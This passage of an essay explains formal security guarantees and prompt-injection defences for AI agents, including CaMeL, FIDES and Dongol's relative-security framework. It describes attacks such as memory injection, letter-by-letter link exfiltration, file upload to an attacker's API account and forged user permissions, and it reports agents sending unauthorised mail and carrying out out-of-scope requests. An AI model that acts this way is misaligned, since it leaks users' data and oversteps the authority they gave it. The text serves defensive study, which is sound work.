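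Both theorems remained true, since the attack does not reveal the key that the two devices agreed on. The attack instead violated the assumption that packet numbers never repeat. The cryptographer Matthew Green's essay *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) explains that people had studied the key exchange and the encryption closely, but apparently nobody had studied the two together. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* later provided the first model detailed enough to detect the attack and the first formal argument that the repaired protocol provides its intended security guarantees.

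The office assistant could fail in much the same way. Suppose the approvals system identifies requests by number, and the mail software resets its numbering to 1 whenever it restarts. An old approval could then release a new record, even though each component met its own specification.

### Spectre: the processor in the model

To save time, a processor may predict the outcome of a check, such as whether a number is within an allowed range, and continue running the program before the check is complete. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results. Engineers had assumed that wrong predictions did not affect security.

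*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that the discarded work leaves traces in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. An attacker can induce the processor to read a secret during a wrong guess and then load a memory location that depends on the secret. The attacker then times later reads to find out which location is in the cache, which reveals the secret. The researchers used this to read another program's memory, which the operating system's process isolation is supposed to prevent. They also wrote a web-page script that read the memory of the browser running it.

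Spectre broke the assumption that work a processor discards leaves nothing an attacker can observe. A proof that one program cannot read another's memory could still be correct for a processor that never runs instructions before knowing whether they are needed, but Intel, AMD and ARM processors in billions of devices do. *Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Google, concluded that on the hardware of the time a programming language could no longer keep secrets from untrusted code in the same process. Google's Chrome browser switched to relying on separate processes, even though Kocher and colleagues had shown that the attack could cross that boundary too.

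seL4's confidentiality proof covers only the channels in its hardware model, so Spectre, which uses a channel outside that model, did not contradict it. The seL4 project openly lists channels that the model leaves out. The list is useful to an engineer who reads it, but it doesn't help a customer who has only heard that the kernel is secure.

Researchers responded by changing the security property. *SPECTECTOR* (2018) introduced speculative non-interference, which compares a program's behaviour with and without the processor's guesses and requires that guessing reveal no extra information. Dongol's criterion for agents adapts a related idea, replacing the processor's wrong guess with an agent's obeying an injected instruction. Murray and van Oorschot caution that engineers may need to add some other obscure processor feature to their models next year.

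### Bugs in verified distributed systems

Famous cases like KRACK and Spectre do not show where proved systems usually fail. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for failures more systematically in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of data consistent across several computers and have machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code.

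Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, and nine of those could make a server crash or hang. Chapar's proof, for instance, assumed a network that delivers every message exactly once, but the software ran on one that can lose or duplicate messages. Two bugs were in specifications and three in the verification tools. To test IronFleet's specification, the researchers changed seven lines of code to switch off the program's protection against carrying out the same request twice, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known the specification did not cover this.

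One of the bugs in Verdi resembled SQL injection. The server used spaces and line breaks to separate commands but did not check for them in user data, so a user could hide extra commands in an ordinary request. The verified part of the system then processed these commands correctly, since nothing marked them as illegitimate. An agent with a verified monitor would have the same problem if the code that passes addresses to the monitor misread them.

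In most of these cases, the connecting code did not behave as the proof required. But Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for errors in the proved protocols themselves and found none, whereas mature systems without proofs have many such errors. They count this as strong evidence that verification works for the parts it covers. They also used this result to decide where to test, and built tools for the unproved parts that detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

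### The case for proof and its critics

Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, insists on proofs mainly because the adversary "acts after the design of the system is completed" and will probably try something the designer did not expect. Goldreich therefore sees little sense in assuming any particular strategy and would allow assumptions only about the adversary's computing abilities. A proof that limits its assumptions about the adversary in this way covers attacks that nobody has thought of.

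A security proof also holds against more inventive attackers, provided that they stay within its model of what attackers can do. Defences without proofs have a poor record against new attacks. Cohen and colleagues point out that many methods for protecting image classifiers seemed to work when first tested, but stronger attackers later broke them. A proof's assumptions can still weaken. For example, someone might find a faster way to factor large numbers, which some proofs assume is hard.

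Goldreich was replying to Koblitz and Menezes (2007), *Another look at "provable security"*, which had appeared online in January 2006, ahead of print. The article argued that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics often has limited relevance to cryptography.

Koblitz and Menezes accept that proofs rule out some categories of attack and force designers to be precise, and that trouble in finding a proof can expose a weakness. They object to the certainty that the word "proof" suggests, and would rather use the word "argument", because any educated person might feel entitled to question an argument. Their 2019 survey lists ten major security claims whose proofs turned out to contain errors. The error in the proof for OAEP, a method of preparing messages for encryption, went unnoticed for seven years. Practical attacks on another scheme, OCB2, appeared in 2018, fourteen years after its publication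 and nine years after it became an international standard.

They also argue that pursuing a proof can make a system worse. When Hugo Krawczyk designed a variant of an existing key-agreement method, he left out a check that his proof did not seem to need. The original designers had included the check to stop a known attack, and some versions of the new method were vulnerable to it.

Goldreich answers that without a proof, people have to trust the designer's intuition, when the adversary's intuition is what matters. A proof that needs assumptions is still useful, because people can judge a short, simple assumption much more easily than a claim that a whole complicated system is secure. Goldreich agrees that "provable security" is a bad name, but for a different reason. He thinks researchers should not call a system secure unless they can show it.

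Goldreich's reply makes a persuasive case for having proofs, but it does not settle the complaint that published proofs are often wrong. Computer checking is a better answer. Koblitz and Menezes were unimpressed by early attempts, including a 2006 program that took 14,800 lines of code to produce a weaker version of the Full Domain Hash proof. The method has since spread, and Dongol's work on agents includes about 31,600 lines of computer-checked proof.

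A computer can check a security proof, but people still have to check that the system described in the proof matches the real one. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published a security proof for the method two Bluetooth devices use to agree on a key. The devices exchange points on a curve, each with two coordinates, and display a short number for their owner to compare. In Lindell's version, the number depended on both coordinates of each point, but in real Bluetooth it depended on only one. Nine years later, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann used the other coordinate to attack every implementation, learning the key a quarter of the time. A computer could have checked every line of Lindell's proof without revealing this difference between his version and real Bluetooth.

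## Agent designs that come with guarantees

Nobody can specify what a language model will do with every possible email, so a guarantee for an agent has to come from the software around the model. The proof has to show that a security property holds for every untrusted text and every model, including a model that follows every instruction in that text. Such a model can still make the agent useless without violating the property.

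The simplest design of this kind is the action selector, one of six in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025). The model translates the user's request into calls from a predefined set and never sees the results, so a stranger's email cannot influence it. An office assistant built this way could open a folder or file a leave request, but it could not answer email. More capable designs let a model read email but restrict what the contents can affect.

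### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting the agent's work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. A controller written in ordinary code carries out the tool calls and passes material between the two models.

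Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch it. The controller stores the text as a variable and gives the privileged model only the variable's name. The privileged model then requests a summary of that variable, so the controller passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as a second variable. The privileged model then instructs the controller to display the second variable. The user sees the summary, but the privileged model sees only the names of the two variables.

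Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model only sorts a message into one of a few fixed categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it on, because an attacker cannot hide an instruction in a fixed category label.

Hostile text cannot trigger a tool call under this design, but it can still corrupt the summary. Willison pointed out that a user might be tricked by such a summary into pasting private data, encoded to disguise it, into an attacker's website. He called his own proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants more complicated to build and less pleasant to use. The protection would also fail if a single careless feature passed untrusted text to the privileged model.

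Two years later, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out another weakness. A user might ask the assistant to send Bob a document and say that Bob's email address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model has to get the address from the quarantined model, which reads the notes. If an attacker has planted text in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model will then send the document to that address, even though it never read the planted text.

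### Fixing the plan in advance

A plan-then-execute agent writes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted content, then keeps to the list. If the office assistant's plan is to read a message, look up an employee and reply, no message can add a fourth step that deletes the mailbox.

But *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* notes that an injection can still manipulate the inputs to the planned calls. A hostile message could change which employee the assistant looks up or where it sends the reply. A fixed plan protects the control flow (the order of steps) but not the data flow (the movement of values between steps). In Bob's case, the assistant carried out the right steps, and the attack succeeded through the data flow.

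### The office assistant under CaMeL

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", protects both. It combines a fixed plan with a quarantined model, and labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, and Willison (2025) explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

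Suppose the office assistant's user types: "Find this morning's message about a travel refund and send the bank details to whoever needs them." The privileged model sees only that sentence. It turns the request into a short program in a restricted version of the Python language, roughly like this:

```
message  = find_email(subject="travel refund")
employee = ask_quarantined("Whose refund is this?", message)
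address  = ask_quarantined("Where should the reply go?", message)
details  = look_up_bank_details(employee)
send_email(to=address, body=details)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line. It fetches the message and gives it to the quarantined model, which returns a name and an email address in a required format. The message may have fooled the quarantined model, so the interpreter treats both answers as no more trustworthy than the message. By the time it reaches the last line, its labels might be these:

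| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| message | An unverified sender | The user and the sender |
| employee | The quarantined model's reading of the message | The user and the sender |
| address | The quarantined model's reading of the message | The user and the sender |
| details | The personnel database, searched with a name taken from the message | Personnel and accounts staff |

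Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the company's policy, which in this example allows bank details to go only to people who may read them. If the address belongs to a stranger, the interpreter stops the email or asks the user to approve it. How convincing the message was doesn't affect the check, because no model takes part in it.

If the address belongs to a colleague in accounts, the email goes out without interruption. An outside travel agency with a legitimate reason to ask would get the same treatment as the stranger. A dishonest colleague in accounts who invents the department head's approval would receive the details, since the policy does not cover approvals. The company could add a rule that every such email needs a matching entry in the approvals system, but CaMeL would not add that rule by itself.

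*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of the tasks. AgentDojo is a benchmark that hides injections in the data of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticizes the choice of Python because some of its features, such as errors that make the program jump to a different place, make it hard to prove where information can flow. The paper recommends a purpose-built language with only simple conditions and loops that are guaranteed to end.

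### Information-flow control

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, a much older technique in which software labels data by origin and secrecy and blocks actions based on those labels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) presents FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that applies the technique to agents that choose their next step after each tool result instead of writing a whole program at the start.

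Each piece of data in FIDES has two labels. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other can list who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, the result is untrusted if either was, and

readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

If Ana, Ben and Cleo may read an email and Ben, Cleo and Dev may read a personnel record, only Ben and Cleo may read a summary of both. A model's answer can draw on anything in its input, so FIDES gives the answer the combined label of everything in that input.

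Ordinary code then checks each tool call. One policy permits a consequential action only if the decision to take it, and the values it uses, come from trusted data. Another permits a message only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents. The second policy does not stop an injection from triggering an email, but it limits what the email can reveal.

Under these rules, once an ordinary office assistant opened one email from outside, everything in its input would count as untrusted, and it could take no consequential action for the rest of the task. FIDES therefore stores untrusted values in variables and shows the model only their names, as in Willison's design. It hides only the values that would change the label of the model's input, so the model can still read a trusted date or amount in the same record. Policies can also treat the parts of a call differently, so a company might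 require a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text in the message body.

Some tasks depend on what a hidden value contains. A user might ask the assistant to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. FIDES can have a quarantined model answer yes or no, and software forces the answer into that format. An answer with *k* possible values carries at most log₂ *k* bits of information, so a yes or no carries at most one. The company can decide to let one bit from a stranger determine whether the assistant creates an event. The stranger can then cause a false event, but cannot turn the task into something else.

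Costa and colleagues proved that their method can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that private data does not flow directly into anything the attacker can observe. This property does not cover what an attacker might infer from which tools the agent calls, or in what order. A stricter property, non-interference, would cover that too, but it would prevent the agent from taking almost any visible action after reading something private.

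### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals, using GPT-4o. They chose an attack in which the attacker knows which tools the agent has. The table shows how many injections succeeded, after the researchers corrected the benchmark's scoring by hand, and the percentage of tasks each agent completed when it wasn't under attack.

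| Agent | Successful injections | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

In the paper's summary, FIDES is 8% ahead of a basic agent, but that basic agent also has policy checks. Averaged over the four settings, the basic agent completed about 84% of tasks without any protection and 42% with the checks. FIDES with protection completed 50%, so it recovered only a small part of the loss. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, its lead over the basic agent with checks grew to 16 points.

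Some of the failures came from GPT-4o's mistakes. It confused the names of variables or called tools it did not need, which made its input untrusted. GPT-4o and o1 are both old models, and newer ones should make fewer such errors. Other failures happened by design, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy prevents. Even a better model cannot complete those tasks unless someone relaxes the policy.

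The zeros in the table also need careful interpretation. The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so their labels fitted the attacks. A company labelling its own data has no such list of attacks. The benchmark's automatic scoring also recorded three successful attacks against the protected FIDES, but the researchers set these aside after reading them. Their reasons for discounting such cases included that the policy allowed the action, as with a Slack message containing no link, or that the attack changed some text but not what the agent did. A company might still object to a stranger posting messages through its assistant.

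The results show that FIDES's protection comes from its policy checks. Without them, it let through 21 injections, about as many as a defence that asks the model at the start which tools it will need and removes the rest. Hiding untrusted text makes it possible to complete tasks under a strict policy.

### Relative security

Explicit secrecy misses some leaks, and non-interference rules out useful agents. PlanTERS, a framework Dongol published in November 2026, offers a different criterion for agents with a fixed plan. It compares the real agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text.

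Let *L*(*X*) be the set of pairs of secrets that an attacker can tell apart by watching agent *X*, for some choice of the text the attacker sends. The agent is relatively secure if

*L*(real agent) ⊆ *L*(reference agent),

so that injections let the attacker distinguish nothing that the task did not already reveal. Dongol's calendar assistant passes, because an injection that makes it send its user's availability reveals only what a polite meeting request would have revealed. If an injection also makes it send a password reset code, the agent fails, because no message makes the reference agent send that code.

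PlanTERS's main result, the fence theorem, generalises the example of the summarising agent that loses its web-fetching tool once it reads an email. If the monitor responds to the agent's first read of untrusted content by permanently withdrawing every tool that an injection could call, the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan. The theorem assumes that each injected instruction leads to a single tool call, and that the model's timing in obeying does not depend on secrets or on the monitor's responses. It covers an attacker who sees the content and order of the agent's messages but not their exact timing.

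Withdrawing an agent's access to a tool too late can still allow a leak. In one of Dongol's examples, the agent reads an email, locks its sending tool, and then reads a secret. Before the lock, an injection in the email can make the agent send data left in its memory from an earlier session.

Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, verified the general theorems and the verdicts on 25 small example agents, some secure and some not. Dongol calls these examples litmus tests. Claude Code helped write the theorems and proofs, and people compared the definitions with those in the paper. A proof applies to a product only if the product meets the proof's assumptions, for instance that every tool call and every piece of untrusted content passes through the monitor.

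One of the modelled attacks shows how a product can fail to meet such an assumption. In 2024 Rehberger found that a web page could make ChatGPT store an instruction in its long-term memory, which then affected later conversations. Dongol's model of the attack restores the agent's tools at the start of each session, on the assumption that a new session contains no hostile text. But the agent loads its memory, including the stored instruction, into the new session. The protection works again once the monitor treats the memory as untrusted.

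Dongol also tested simplified versions of CaMeL's labels. In one example, a quarantined model writes a reply using the user's private notes and a stranger's email. The labels mark the reply as private, so the monitor refuses to send it even when it contains nothing from the notes. In another example, the plan sends the stranger a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers are public, so the monitor allows either one. A manipulated model can base its answer on the notes and so leak one bit about them to the stranger. CaMeL has a stricter mode intended to close this channel, but Dongol leaves that mode for future work.

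Dongol excludes attacks that leak nothing, such as deleting the user's mailbox. Dongol also excludes agents whose model chooses each step as it goes, systems of several agents, tools whose answers depend on the query (such as a search engine that the attacker runs), and mistakes by the planner.

Even for leaks, the basic definition can be too permissive. For example, an agent might tell strangers whether they have guessed a secret correctly. A stranger can tell any two possible secrets apart by guessing one of them, so the reference agent already distinguishes every pair. An injection that reveals the whole secret at once therefore counts as relatively secure. Dongol gives a stricter definition that rules out this case, and the fence satisfies it.

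### False content, wrong policies and open-ended tasks

An attacker who cannot change an agent's steps or send its data to the wrong place can still supply false information through a data flow the policy allows. Costa and colleagues note that an email could make a quarantined model produce an empty summary, so the user would never learn what the other messages contained. Under CaMeL, a message that named the wrong employee would make the agent send that person's bank details to the accounts department, which the policy allows. A stricter policy could require every value to come from a trusted source, but then the agent could not act on anything it learned from an outside email.

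Someone also has to write the policies that these designs enforce. Debenedetti and colleagues list this as a limitation of CaMeL, since users have to specify rules and keep them up to date. Willison doubts that ordinary users can do this, because he has worked in application security for two decades and still has not fully mastered the permission system of Amazon's cloud service. In *Protecting Context and Prompts*, Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) attach a signed policy to each instruction and prove that instructions derived from it can never gain permissions. But if the original policy lets the assistant send bank details to anyone in the company, the proof does not protect against a dishonest colleague.

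Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads are harder still. Costa and colleagues count 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks as this kind, but about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks. The office assistant's standing instruction to deal with routine requests is another example, because no model can write a useful plan for the morning's mail before anything has read it.

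One compromise is to have the quarantined model sort each message into a category such as "schedule a meeting", "send an out-of-office reply" or "forward", each of which would trigger a fixed plan. Strangers could choose among the plans but could not add new ones. This works for an office with a few kinds of routine request, but it gives up the flexibility that made a general agent attractive. According to the summary of the six design patterns that Willison (2025) quotes in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, the patterns "constrain the actions of agents to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks".

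When a policy can neither allow nor rule out an action, these systems usually ask the user. The guarantee then depends partly on the user's decision, and people who have to approve many actions tend to stop reading them. It also depends on what the approval covers. In one of Dongol's examples, the user approves a reply, and the approval permits the agent's next outgoing message, whatever it says. An injection can use the approval first to send private data, and the monitor then blocks the real reply because the approval has already been used. If the approval covers only the exact text, an injected message goes out only when it is identical to the one the user approved. An attacker who can time the messages precisely may still learn whether the private data equals the approved text.

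### Sandboxes, Lockdown Mode and Safe Url

Developers can also restrict what the agent can reach instead of tracking individual values. A sandbox, which Rehberger recommended for programming agents, is much easier to build than CaMeL. But an ordinary sandbox does not distinguish private data from other data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* gives the example of a sandbox that permits email, where an injection can make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible message.

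OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a stricter version of this approach. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The mode also switches off or limits features that could carry data out, including images in responses, file downloads and agent mode. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. Company administrators can keep chosen apps, and chosen actions within them, available, so the protection partly depends on their choices.

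OpenAI considers the mode unnecessary for most people. Willison (2026) welcomed it, but inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined data thief. OpenAI's announcement partly supports this inference by acknowledging that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address the risks of some network features.

Outside Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT relies on Safe Url, the control that looks for private information being sent to a third party, for example inside a web address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a list of reputable sites is not enough because many of them have links that redirect visitors elsewhere, so a request can begin at a trusted site and end at an attacker's.

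Safe Url checks the exact address instead. OpenAI keeps an index of public web addresses, compiled by a crawler that has no access to users' conversations. If an address is in the index, it existed independently of the conversation and is unlikely to contain the user's secrets, so the agent may open it automatically. Otherwise the agent has to try another site, or the user sees a warning and decides whether to open it. OpenAI claims protection only against quiet leaks through the address itself, and the page may still contain false information or hostile instructions.

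A deterministic rule also has to apply everywhere. OpenAI introduced an earlier address check in December 2023. According to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, Rehberger found ways around that check, and ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps did not have it.

### Two rules with gaps

Two of Anthropic's rules failed even though the software enforced them. One let Claude's chat assistant open a web address only if the user had typed it, the search tool had returned it, or it appeared on a page the assistant had already opened.

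Ayush Paul's letter-by-letter attack, which became public in July 2026, used only permitted addresses. Each click chose among 26 links, one for each letter, so a ten-letter name took ten clicks. Each choice revealed up to log₂ 26 bits, or about 4.7. Dongol's plan that sends a 1 or a 0 leaks in the same way, because each message is harmless but the choice between them carries the secret. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic, which said it had already found the problem itself, stopped the tool from following links on the pages it fetches. The fix removes the channel Paul used, but it also prevents the tool from browsing a site from page to page.

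The other rule was a list of allowed domains. In January 2026 Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work that runs in an isolated environment and by default can contact only certain internet domains. One of these hosts Anthropic's API, which customers use to access its models and store files. Two days after the release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that a malicious document could make the agent upload the user's files through the API to an attacker's account, where the attacker could collect them. The list did not prevent this because every request went to an allowed domain.

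The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection* reports that the attack needed no human approval and worked on both Haiku and Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. A proof that Cowork contacted only the listed domains would have been correct throughout the attack. But the list only limited which companies could receive data, and the user's security depended on whose account at the company received it. *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and was updating Cowork's virtual machine.

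Rehberger had already reported the same gap in Claude's tool for running code. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* suggested a better rule, under which the sandbox would let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. That rule would have stopped PromptArmor's upload, and the sandbox could have enforced it as strictly as it enforced the list of domains.

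## Whether an agent can be immune to manipulation

The designs in the previous section limit what a deceived agent can do, but a stranger can still deceive it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that any autonomous agent that has to act on claims it cannot check will remain open to deception, however well developers train it. They support this with a short proof that depends heavily on its assumptions. Other researchers are pessimistic because of how current models process text and the limits on what filters can compute. A better model or a different design could remove some of those obstacles, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument would apply even to a person doing the agent's job.

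### Contextual integrity

The argument starts from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. A doctor may send a patient's diagnosis to a specialist, but sending it to the patient's employer would break the norms of medicine. Nissenbaum describes each norm by five parameters: the sender, the receiver, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition that permits the flow, such as consent or a legal duty.

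Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory from disclosing information to taking actions. They treat an action as a flow from whoever requested it, through the agent, to whoever it affects. The travel-refund email would break down like this:

| Parameter | What the email implies | What may be true instead |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | A colleague who handles refunds | A stranger using the colleague's name |
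| Receiver | The accounts department | A mailbox the stranger controls |
| Subject | An employee who is owed money | An employee who never travelled |
| Type of information or action | Details needed for a routine payment | Details useful for fraud |
| Transmission principle | The department head approved the request | Nobody approved it |

Many familiar attacks supply a false value for one of these parameters. An attacker who formats text to look like a system message gives a false sender, and one who tells the agent to disregard earlier instructions claims authority they don't have. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect attackers to turn to plausible lies about the situation as models get better at ignoring crude attempts like these.

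An agent that gets all five parameters right still has to judge whether the action is legitimate. In one example, an email asks the assistant to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and the company may lose the account. Confirming the meeting serves the user's interests if the story is true, but the sender could have invented the story to exploit the assistant's concern for those interests.

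### The proof

The argument applies when an action, such as sending an employee's bank details, is right or wrong depending on a fact that the agent cannot check before it decides. An attacker must also be able to send the same message an honest person would, without contradicting anything the agent has checked. The agent then has the same information in both cases, so it has no basis for treating them differently.

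The formal version calls a state of the world *w*, and everything the agent can go on in that state *O*(*w*). This includes verified evidence, unverified claims, memory, earlier messages and the results of any checks. Take an action *a* and two states. In *w*⁺ the action is appropriate. In *w*⁻ it is inappropriate, and an attacker has produced the unverified part of what the agent observes. Suppose that

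*O*(*w*⁺) = *O*(*w*⁻).

A policy assigns each observation a probability of performing *a*. Since the observation is the same in both states, so is the probability. Call it *q*. In *w*⁻ the attack succeeds with probability *q*, and in *w*⁺ the agent wrongly blocks a legitimate action with probability 1 − *q*. The two error rates always add up to 1:

*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1.

At least one of the two error probabilities must therefore be one half or more. An agent that always responds the same way to the same observation has a *q* of 0 or 1, so it is certain to make one of the two errors.

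Greater intelligence doesn't help, because the proof allows the policy to use the observation in any way. If a clever agent could spot a clue, such as an odd return address, the two observations would differ and the theorem would not apply to them.

For the office assistant, suppose department heads approve some refunds by phone, so that the approvals system has no entry for them. In *w*⁺ the head approved this refund on Monday. In *w*⁻ the head has never heard of it. The email is identical, and a search of the approvals system finds nothing either way. Imagine that 100 honest requests and 10 dishonest ones of this kind arrive in a year:

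| Probability of sending the details (*q*) | Expected breaches | Honest requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 90 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 |

A low but positive *q* is a weaker compromise than it looks, because attackers can try again. If *q* is 0.1 and the assistant decides independently each time, an attacker who sends 22 such emails has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

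### What happened when researchers attacked agents

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian ran several experiments on how agents handle claims of this kind. They gave two agents that could send mail the paired emails on which Meta's classifiers had scored near chance. Half of these emails contained a claim that the assistant was authorized to act. One agent ran on Llama 3.3 70B, and the other on SecAlign, a version of the same model with extra training against prompt injection.

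When the user had asked only for something like a summary, neither agent should have sent anything. The Llama agent sent mail in 54.0% of cases when the email claimed authority and in 49.8% when it did not. The false claim of authority made little difference, and the main fault was that the agent didn't respect the user's limits. SecAlign did worse, at 88.2% and 85.1%. When the user had authorised replies, both agents sent them more than 97% of the time.

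SecAlign's training also made the agent worse at warning about suspicious content. On 4,300 injections written by people for a public challenge, neither agent sent any mail. But when the researchers asked for a warning about suspicious content, the Llama agent flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign flagged 54.6%. These results are evidence against one training method on one fairly old model, and they don't show what better training could do.

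In one experiment, one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 attacked another. The attacker was given the target's standing instructions and wrote emails to make the target send a message its user had not authorised. After each failure, a third model explained what had gone wrong and the attacker revised its email. The attacker had three independent runs of up to 15 attempts in each of 150 scenarios. It succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails without revision. Its first email was enough in 61.4% of cases.

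Most of the successful emails contained an invented earlier message from the user, which the target treated as the user's permission. When sent unchanged to other models, the best emails worked 92.6% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% on GPT-5.2 and 63.3% on GPT-5.4.

The 96.7% figure comes from an agent in an unusually weak position. Its instructions were to take any action it judged appropriate without asking the user first. It could only send email, so it could not search the user's sent messages for the one the attacker had invented. Any email it sent counted as a successful attack, even a harmless acknowledgement. The result shows how easily an attacker can defeat an agent's judgement when the agent cannot check the attacker's claims, but it is weak evidence about an assistant with access to records.

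Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tried attacks that relied on persuasion, such as warnings that delay would cause harm, and told the attacking model not to invent any permission. These attacks rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They succeeded 79.0% of the time against GPT-5.2, but the attacking model often invented permission anyway, so the researchers treat the figure as illustrative.

Two further tests involved no deception. In the first, a user delegated some tasks to the agent, and a colleague later asked for something outside those tasks. The researchers compared agents that had first handled one to ten proper requests from that colleague with agents that had handled none. In the second, a colleague's email combined an authorised internal task with a request to write to someone outside the organisation, which the user had not approved. Some agents had an explicit rule that outside mail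 needed the user's approval.

| Model | Out-of-scope requests carried out, no history | The same, with history | Unapproved outside mail, no explicit rule | The same, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% | 6% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% | 34% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | – | – | 65% | 12% |

The agents with a history still carried out at least 93% of proper requests, so they had not simply become more reluctant to act. History and explicit rules both give an agent more evidence about what its user wants, which the theorem suggests should help. But an attacker who takes part in the early exchanges can also shape the history.

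### How much ambiguity verification removes

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their theorem does not show that every deployment has indistinguishable pairs. Whether a deployment has them depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker controls and which norm applies. A trusted source that told the agent whether an action was appropriate would remove the pair.

The "may always" in the paper's title therefore rests on a further argument, that attackers can invent an unlimited variety of situations while each method of verification covers only some of them. A digital signature shows who sent a message but not whether its contents are true. Asking the user works only if the user is available and knows the answer, and records contain only what somebody entered.

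This claim is plausible, but it matters less than it seems to, because a company can verify the honest requests it wants the assistant to grant and refuse everything else, without checking every story a stranger could invent. Suppose the company tells department heads to record their phone approvals, and 95 of the year's 100 honest requests now have an entry. If outsiders cannot create entries, the assistant can grant those 95 and refuse the other 15 requests, which are the ten attacks and five honest requests. Without records, even the best policy could stop all ten attacks only by blocking all 100 honest requests.

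*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it helps ten leading models to have information about who wrote what and what the user is allowed to do. It uses 135 pairs of scenarios in which the same request is authorised in one scenario and unauthorised in the other. In one pair, a memo asks the agent to send a client's contact list to a colleague. A verified colleague wrote the memo in one scenario, and an unverified outsider wrote it in the other. The models first went through the pairs without any of this information.

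Without that information, the two halves were identical to the model, as in the theorem. The models carried out about 60% of the unauthorised requests and failed to carry out about 39% of the authorised ones. These error rates total 99%, and the theorem predicts 100%, apart from chance variation. Siu and colleagues then added a label showing the verified author of each document and a list of the actions the session permitted. The error rates fell to about 15% and 37%, a total of 52%. The models got both halves right in 49% of pairs, up from 5.8%.

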